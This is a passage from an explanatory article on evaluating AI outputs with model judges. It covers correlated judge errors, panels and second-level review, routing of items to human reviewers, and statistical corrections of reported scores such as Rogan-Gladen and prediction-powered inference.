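Each judge has error rate *ε*, and *ρ̄* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The variance of the share of judges who are wrong on an item isn't the same as the majority's error rate, but it shows how the benefit of a panel shrinks as errors become more correlated. With three independent judges, the variance is a third of a single judge's. With a correlation of 0.5 it is two-thirds, and with a correlation of 1 the two extra judges don't reduce it at all.

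The researchers formed all ten possible three-judge juries from their five most accurate judges. The best jury reached 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, Phi-4. That gap is about 39 verdicts out of 64,824, and it is smaller than the standard error of each score, about 0.12 points. Luck probably also helped this jury, since it was the best of ten. Seven of the ten juries did worse than Phi-4 alone. If the judges in the best jury had made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 97% of the time.

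*SLMJury* attributes the tiny gain to judges that share most of their mistakes. Some of those mistakes may be faults in the reference labels. A program produced the labels by extracting each tested model's answer and comparing it with the answer key, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have misclassified some cases. The five judges all scored between 79.4% and 79.7% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and between 87.8% and 88.0% on the easier of two school science tests. One would expect scores this close if the judges were right and the labels were wrong on a fixed set of items. This explanation is a guess, but if it is correct, some errors in extracting answers were counted as errors in judging them.

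Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The correct label was the one most people chose. Kohli converts the average correlation into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges that would give the same variance:

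effective votes = *K* / [1 + (*K* − 1) · *ρ̄*]

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or with a standard statistical model of annotator errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

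Kohli also found about two effective votes on a test of pairwise preferences, which is closer to judging a model's response than deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli identified that judge after seeing the results. An evaluator without labelled examples wouldn't know which judge to pick, and using a panel at least avoids the risk of picking the worst one.

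*SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check labels for e-commerce data. The panel outperformed every individual judge, even though it had only about 2.6 effective votes. The results probably differ between panels because some have more evenly matched judges. If one judge is much better than the others, they will often outvote it when it is right.

A panel's composition matters more than its size. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. Adding a model from another developer therefore helps more than running the same model with another prompt.

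### Confident errors that other judges repeat

A panel of judges would be most useful for catching one judge's confident mistakes, because nobody would think to check them. *JEV vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested how often other judges repeat such mistakes. It compared Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, with three low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All four judged material such as learner essays and chatbot replies against the same written criteria.

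The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales, 84 in all. The median verdict of the three language models matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of them. Of the other two median verdicts, one was correct and one was a different wrong answer.

Because of how the researchers chose these items, 82 out of 84 is not the general rate at which a panel misses errors. Across all of Jev's errors, 57.7% to 67.5% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, depending on the dataset. Some repetition is unsurprising, since all the judges tended to give lower grades than people did. To allow for this, the researchers checked how often each model gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. From those rates, they expected 50.3% of verdicts on the 84 items to repeat Jev's answer, but 96.0% did.

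It's also unclear how many of these were errors. On the datasets with several human raters per item, the raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 sampled items. In one of the unanimous cases, three people agreed that a reply made good use of a fact supplied with the conversation, but the record contained no fact. All the judges said the reply didn't use one, which seems right. When every model disagrees with a human label, the label is worth checking too.

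The researchers repeated the test with a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider. The median language model repeated 73 of the Decider's 84 most confident errors. On learner essays, however, the language models repeated the Decider's wrong answers no more often than expected.

In the comparison with Jev, the median of the three language models was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge on any of the nine datasets. On the essays, it was 12.8 points less accurate. All four judges were wrong on 64% of the essay grades, so no voting rule could have chosen the correct grade in those cases.

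### Letting a second judge overturn the first

A second-level judge has an advantage over a voter because it can read the first judge's reasoning and look for the mistake, but it can also replace a good verdict with a bad one. Biskupski and Kleber tested second-level judging with six models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B, and three prompts for the first judgment. Each model reviewed its own work. It received the original task and its full first output, then returned "correct" if it agreed, or "not_correct" with a new explanation and verdict if it disagreed.

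The F1 score fell for nearly all combinations of model and prompt. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that deserved the flag) and recall (the share of responses deserving a flag that received one). GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost about 0.01 on average, while Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma2 9B had the largest drops.

A loss of 0.01 on 534 items is a handful of verdicts, and one person supplied all the reference labels. It is therefore safer to conclude only that the review didn't help the stronger models, even though it required an extra call with a longer prompt. Biskupski and Kleber connect this result to earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who found that when language models review their own answers without outside feedback, they often fail to improve them and sometimes make them worse.

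The review also created new reading problems. Qwen2.5 7B broke the output format much more often as a reviewer, especially on items with two questions and answers or with extra reference answers. A second-level judge also writes its verdict as text, so that verdict needs its own reading step.

Overturning verdicts can lower accuracy. Suppose the first judge is right on 900 of 1,000 items, and a reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong verdicts but overturns 5% of the right ones. The reviewer fixes 40 verdicts and spoils 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. To break even at this starting accuracy, the reviewer has to overturn wrong verdicts at nine times the rate it overturns right ones.

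Debate has a similar weakness. In *SLMJury*, three judges gave verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their own over up to five rounds. Every debate was less accurate than its strongest member alone. The best debate scored 87.04%, while a single copy of the same model scored 87.81%. The researchers think a judge can abandon a correct verdict when another judge is confidently wrong.

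These experiments mostly used small or older models, and Biskupski and Kleber never had one model review another's work. A stronger reviewer, or one that can run a calculation, might do better.

### The case for judging the judges

Silva and colleagues are more optimistic in their survey. They call second-level judging a promising direction and report gains in several studies. In the most relevant one, Li and colleagues (2025) had several models score each judgment against a rubric and kept only those that scored above a threshold. According to the survey, this improved precision on JudgeBench by more than 15%, and by 8% over a baseline with a single reviewing model.

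This is filtering, and it doesn't require the reviewers to produce a better verdict. Precision here is the share of kept judgments that are right. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts and 700 are right. A filter that keeps 500, of which 425 are right, raises precision from 70% to 85%, but it leaves 500 answers without a verdict. Those are probably the harder ones, so dropping them would bias the reported score. Sending them to people would be a good use of the filter. The study was small, with 350 judgments.

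Two of the other gains came from training. Wu and colleagues (2025) used a model's reviews of its own judgments as training data, and its win rate on a benchmark of chat responses rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. This shows that the model learned to write responses that the benchmark's judge preferred, not that a reviewer makes existing verdicts more accurate. Trivedi and colleagues (2024) trained judges on comparisons between their own judgments and reported better explanations and scores. Ma and colleagues (2025) did test reviewers that choose or combine the verdicts of several judges, and found them about as consistent under bias tests as a single judge, with a modest improvement in position bias.

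The survey says in its conclusion that stacking layers of models "has limited value" because the models share biases and reviewing mostly checks whether a judgment is internally consistent, not whether it is true.

### Using disagreement to choose what people read

Disagreement between models is a poor way to settle a verdict but a good way to choose items for people to read. With the two readers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, a person who reads the 196 items they disagree on will find 98 of the first reader's errors, compared with about four in 196 random items.

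Labels need checking even when judges agree. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. If their errors were independent, judges this accurate would almost never all agree on a wrong label.

To measure the reading step's effect, people read the items on which two readers differ and a sample of those on which they agree. An evaluator can extend that procedure to catch mistakes in judging as well:

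1. If the budget allows, have a judge from another model family assess the same answers, and run both readers on its text too.
2. Sort the flagged items into two groups. If two readers differ on one judge's text, the problem is probably in the reading step. If the readers agree on each text but the judges differ, the problem is in the judging.
3. Draw the random sample of items on which everything agrees separately for each stored label. If a parser turns "incorrect" into "correct", all its errors will be among the items stored as "correct".
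4. Shuffle the items and hide the stored labels. Once people have written down which verdict a text commits to, show them the reference answer and ask whether that verdict is right.

Asking reviewers separately which verdict the judge's text gives and whether that verdict is right keeps them from "correcting" the judge when they are meant to be checking the parser. It can also save money, because almost anyone can identify the verdict in a text, but deciding whether a proof is valid may take an expert.

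The rarer the error an evaluator wants to find, the larger the sample in step 3 needs to be. In the example with correlated readers, about 1% of the agreed items are wrong. A random sample of 100 has a 65% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 96% chance. Unanimous errors as common as those Kohli reports would probably show up in a sample of 30. One error is enough to show that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label, but estimating the error rate and adjusting the score for it takes more labels.

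### When another layer is worth paying for

If a layer changes verdicts, the evaluator needs a set of human-labelled items that were not used to design the layer. The gain in accuracy is the number of verdicts the layer corrects minus the number it makes wrong, all divided by the number of items. Any new parse failures count against the layer.

The number of verdicts changed matters as well as the gain in accuracy. Suppose an added layer of checking fixes 12 verdicts out of 300 and spoils 5. Accuracy rises by 2.3 points, but if the layer were equally likely to fix a verdict or spoil one, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in seven. A split of 20 fixed and 5 spoiled would happen by chance much less often.

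A panel of judges should be compared with the best single judge the evaluator could have used, chosen on items that aren't part of the comparison. Comparing a panel with its average member is too easy a test, and Kohli notes that an influential early study in favour of panels did this. Three judges also cost about three times as much as one, so the evaluator should consider whether that money could pay for a stronger judge or a few hundred human labels instead.

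A layer that only flags items should be judged differently, by whether people find more errors per hour reading flagged items than reading random ones. A layer can also be worthwhile because it saves money. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to a language model. The system never beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 points, but on most datasets it came close to the best language model's accuracy for less than half the cost.

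## Correcting the score with human-labelled examples

Human labels can also correct a score without anyone finding or removing the individual errors. If an evaluator uses the labels to measure what share of correct answers a pipeline accepts, and what share of wrong ones, a short calculation converts the reported score into the true accuracy.

### How judge errors and reading errors combine

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, so it accepts 95% of the correct answers and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. The reading step stores 97% of the judge's "correct" verdicts and 3% of its "incorrect" verdicts as "correct".

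A correct answer can get the label "correct" in two ways. Either the judge accepts it and the reading step keeps the verdict, or the judge rejects it and the reading step reverses the verdict. The combined chance is:

0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.923

For a wrong answer, it is:

0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.124

The reported score is therefore:

0.70 × 0.923 + 0.30 × 0.124 = 0.683, or 68.3%

Out of 1,000 stored labels, about 91 are wrong. These errors partly cancel, since 54 correct answers lose credit and 37 wrong ones gain it, so the score is only 1.7 points too low. With a perfect reading step the score would be 69.5%, so the reading step causes most of the shortfall even though the judge makes about twice as many mistakes.

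The errors cancel differently for other models. A model with a true accuracy of 40% would score 44.4% on the same pipeline, so the true 30-point gap between the two models would be measured as 24 points.

### Working back to the true accuracy

Let *θ* be the true accuracy and *p* the reported score. Let *s* be the share of correct answers that the pipeline stores as "correct" (its sensitivity), and *f* the share of wrong answers that it stores as "correct" (1 minus its specificity). The calculation above then becomes:

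*p* = *s* · *θ* + *f* · (1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives:

*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, that is (0.683 − 0.124) / (0.923 − 0.124) = 0.70, the true accuracy. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first posted in November 2025.

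To measure *s* and *f*, people label a set of answers, and the evaluator compares their labels with those the pipeline stored. The comparison has to use the stored labels, not the verdicts in the judge's text. With the rates for the judge's text verdicts, 0.95 and 0.10, the formula gives 68.6% instead of 70%.

The mistake can be much worse when the reading errors all go one way. Suppose a parser misses 20% of the same judge's "correct" verdicts and the program counts them as wrong. The reported score is 55.6%, and correcting it with the judge's own rates gives 53.6%, which is further from the true score than the uncorrected figure. Correcting it with the rates for the whole pipeline, 0.76 and 0.08, gives the true score of 70%.

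Any change to the parser also changes *s* and *f*. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a creativity benchmark, found that 23 of its 35 programs for collecting judges' ratings used a parser that stored a zero when it failed and sometimes picked up a stray number. The fault affected only 0.32% of ratings. After fixing a fault like this, an evaluator can reuse the existing human labels but needs to run the labelled examples through the new parser.

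The rates also depend on what the program does when it finds no verdict, so the evaluator has to choose that rule first. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge checked responses against a ten-item list, and a response passed if it had at least five items. The pass-or-fail decisions were right for 92.8% of the 180 responses with readable output. Counting the 30 without readable output as errors lowers the figure to 79.5%.

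If the evaluator drops missing verdicts, the correction estimates accuracy only on items with readable verdicts, and the remaining items still need worst-case bounds. Counting missing verdicts as "incorrect" is simpler here. The lost "correct" verdicts lower the measured sensitivity, and the formula corrects for this if verdicts go missing equally often in the labelled examples and the main run.

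### What the correction costs in precision

Nobody knows *s* and *f* exactly, and errors in estimating them carry over into the corrected score. Lee and colleagues base their confidence interval on this variance, with small adjustments for small samples:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *θ*² · *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *θ*)² · *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] / (*s* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of answers that only the pipeline has marked, *m*₁ is the number of human-labelled answers that are correct, and *m*₀ is the number that are wrong. More judge calls shrink the first term but do not change the other two.

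Suppose the evaluator in the example has 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, of which 140 are correct and 60 wrong. The corrected score is then accurate to about ±6.1 points at 95% confidence. The 200 human labels alone would give ±6.4 points, so adding the judge's verdicts barely improves the precision.

The raw score would also usually be closer to 70% than the corrected score, because its bias is only 1.7 points and it varies much less. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis by Matthias Greiner that found the same problem in disease testing. But an evaluator can't know the bias is small without labelling some answers.

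Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone. If a pipeline's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.854, even with unlimited judged answers. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' responses, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

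With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, however, their 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

The paper's other proposal is to divide the labels unevenly between correct and wrong answers. The evaluator labels about ten of each, estimates the error rates, and then calculates the split that gives the shortest interval:

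*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1/*p* − 1) · √(*f* / (1 − *s*))

For the example, this suggests about 126 correct answers and 74 wrong ones, and the interval is still ±6.1 points. The gain is larger when the two error rates are far apart. Nobody knows which answers are correct until people have labelled them, so the method suits an evaluator who already has a labelled pool. Choosing answers by their stored label instead would distort the rates. For example, if people labelled mostly answers stored as "correct", the measured sensitivity would be too high.

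### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the score without estimating the two error rates. People label a random sample of the answers. The evaluator then measures how far off the pipeline's score is on that sample and adjusts the full score by the same amount.

For example, people might accept 139 of 200 sampled answers (69.5%) while the pipeline accepts 135 (67.5%). The pipeline's score is 2 points too low on the sample, so the evaluator adds 2 points to the pipeline's score of 68.3% on the other 1,000 answers and reports 70.3%.

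A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight the judge deserves:

estimate = human score on sample + *λ* · (pipeline score on the other answers − pipeline score on sample)

With *λ* = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with *λ* = 0 it ignores the judge. PPI++ picks the value that gives the smallest variance, which is close to 0 for a poor judge. The variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give these results for the example:

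| Method | Centre of the estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 68.3% | ±2.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 70% | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 70% | ±6.1 points |
| PPI | 70% | ±5.1 points |
| PPI++ | 70% | ±4.4 points |

With PPI++, the 200 labels give an estimate as precise as about 410 labels would without a judge. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For binary labels, well-tuned PPI++ does as well as any standard method can.

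Rogan-Gladen and PPI++ differ most when the judge is weak. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict how people voted when comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 10% of the votes available as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. But the labelled votes numbered only 41 to 49, and they alone would give an interval 24 to 26 points wide. The judges therefore added no visible precision, and PPI++ mainly kept their errors from making the estimate much worse.

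PPI loses its advantage when the labels come from a different set of answers. Suppose the evaluator reuses an old labelled set in which half the answers are correct. The pipeline reports 52.4% there, which is 2.4 points too high, so PPI subtracts 2.4 points from 68.3% and gets 66%. The adjustment goes the wrong way because the pipeline scores weak models too high and strong ones too low. Rogan-Gladen still gives 70%, as Lee and colleagues emphasise, because *s* and *f* don't depend on how many answers are correct. They may depend on other things, and most of the serious failures occur when they do.

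### Corrected scores below 0% and above 100%

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, measured how often four models recommend items that aren't in a catalog. A judge decided whether each recommended title matched a catalog entry, and a person labelled 201 of the recommendations. For the film catalog MovieLens, the models' rates of invented titles ranged from 0.6% to 2.7% according to the judge. After a Rogan-Gladen correction, three of the four rates were negative.

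Ravikumar attributes this to having only three labelled examples of invented MovieLens titles. The published figures suggest a more specific cause, a single error by the judge. They imply that 43 MovieLens items were labelled, 40 of them real films, and that the judge failed to find one of those films. One in 40 is 2.5%, so the formula subtracts 2.5 points from every model's rate, and three of the rates were lower than that. On the Amazon toy catalog, where invented titles were common, the correction only moved the range from 49–61% to 44–65%.

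The study compared six ways of matching titles, and their scores on F1, the usual summary of accuracy, barely differed. A rule that declared every title to be in the catalog scored 0.78, higher than one of the real matching rules. Net error is a better guide for choosing a pipeline, because opposite errors cancel in an average. The chosen judge made 8 false acceptances and 16 false rejections, so its rate was only 4 points off.

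Corrections can also overshoot. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of seven judges, 30 of 35 corrected values exceeded 100%. The paper attributes this to error rates measured on a harder mix of items than the subsets being corrected. That can't be the whole cause, because five of the seven overall scores exceeded 100% even though they used the same items as the error rates. The other cause is probably that the formula is meant to correct the share of answers a judge accepts, but was applied to the judges' own accuracy.

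### A judge barely better than chance

The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by *s* − *f*, which is called Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect pipeline and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. In the running example, *J* is 0.80, the product of the judge's *J* of 0.85 and the reading step's *J* of 0.94. If *J* is 0.1, dividing by it makes any error in the numerator ten times larger.

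*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge can have high accuracy and still have a low *J*. Suppose a judge accepts 98% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. If the model being judged is right 95% of the time, the judge's verdicts are about 94% accurate, but *J* is only 0.08.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a judge monitoring customer-transaction agents reported no failures in one batch. The paper argues that, without human data, this result puts no upper limit on the true failure rate. That is too strong if the judge's sensitivity is known. With a sensitivity of 0.2 and no false alarms, zero flags in 300 conversation turns would still rule out a failure rate much above 5%. But the paper's measurements don't allow this calculation, because they give sensitivity per type of failure and the formula needs it per turn.

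### Error rates that differ between models

Measuring *s* and *f* once and reusing them avoids the expense of labelling answers from every tested model, but it works only if the pipeline makes the same errors on every model's answers. Suppose an old and a new model are both right half the time, and the pipeline accepts 90% of correct answers from each, but 40% of the old model's wrong answers and 60% of the new one's. The pipeline reports 65% for the old model and 75% for the new one, and correcting both with the old model's rates gives 50% and 70%. The correction doubles the false gap from 10 points to 20 because it divides by the old model's *J* of 0.5.

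In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found such differences among 35 coding agents that tried to fix 250 real software bugs, with software tests supplying the true labels. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of the failed fixes, depending on the agent, and all three judges tended to accept failed fixes from stronger agents more often. When Li compared successive versions of agents, the difference between their uncorrected judge scores was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points.

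Fiedler shows that the result can even favour the wrong model with high confidence. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B is 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
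| Rogan-Gladen, shared rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Only PPI++ puts the right model ahead, and it exaggerates the lead. The *J* values were a warning sign, at 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends publishing *J* for each model and the difference between models, both with confidence intervals. Passing this check isn't enough, because on maths questions the difference in *J* was consistent with zero for both judges, yet shared rates still gave Qwen a false lead of 6 to 9 points when the models were really tied.

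A judge's error rate can differ between models even if the judge doesn't recognise them. Suppose it accepts 10% of short wrong answers and 50% of long ones, regardless of which model wrote them. If 20% of model A's wrong answers are long and 80% of model B's are, the judge accepts 18% of A's wrong answers and 42% of B's. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that extra judge calls don't always fix this. In this example, taking the majority of three independent calls cuts the 10% to about 3% but leaves the 50% unchanged, so the gap between the models grows from 24 points to about 28.

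If the evaluator knows what causes the errors, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for each group, such as short and long responses. Otherwise, it is safer to label current answers from every model in the comparison. Li recommends labelling both versions' attempts at the same tasks and applying PPI++ to the difference. With 80 labelled tasks, using the judge made the interval only 5% narrower, so it doesn't save much work here.

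### Repeated judgments in place of labels

An evaluator can try to estimate the error rates without human labels by using a latent-class model, in which the correctness of each answer is a hidden variable. The evaluator asks the judge about each answer several times. If the judge accepts some answers nine or ten times out of ten and others once or twice, the model treats them as two groups, correct and wrong, and estimates each group's size and error rate.

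The standard version assumes that repeated verdicts on the same answer are independent, given whether the answer is correct. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with seven open-weight judges, three prompts and 250 human-labelled answers, collecting ten verdicts for each combination. On the 150 answers split evenly between correct and wrong, ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a judge that misjudged an answer once usually did so again.

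The standard model wrongly treats this consistency as accuracy. It underestimated the judges' total error rate (the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate, or 1 − *J*) in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. None of its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the rate calculated from the human labels.

Zhang and Martinez added a parameter for the correlation, which requires at least five verdicts per answer. On the evenly split answers, the new intervals for false acceptance contained the human value 90% of the time, but they were 53 points wide on average.

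Parsing mattered less than correlation in this study. The parser found a verdict in 94.2% of the 52,500 outputs. The total error rate changed by at most 0.061 depending on whether the other outputs were counted as acceptances, counted as rejections or dropped. This suggests that missing verdicts had little effect, but it doesn't test for misread ones. If a parser turns "incorrect" into "correct" every time, all ten verdicts agree, and the latent-class model gives the answer a probability of being correct close to 1.

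A few human labels help more than further repetition. For judges with a positive *J*, labelling 10% of the answers cut the average error in estimated accuracy from 12.2 points to 2.7. This drop somewhat overstates the benefit, because Zhang and Martinez used the known truth to choose a labelled sample with nearly the same share of correct answers as the full set. The labels did not improve the verdicts on individual answers.
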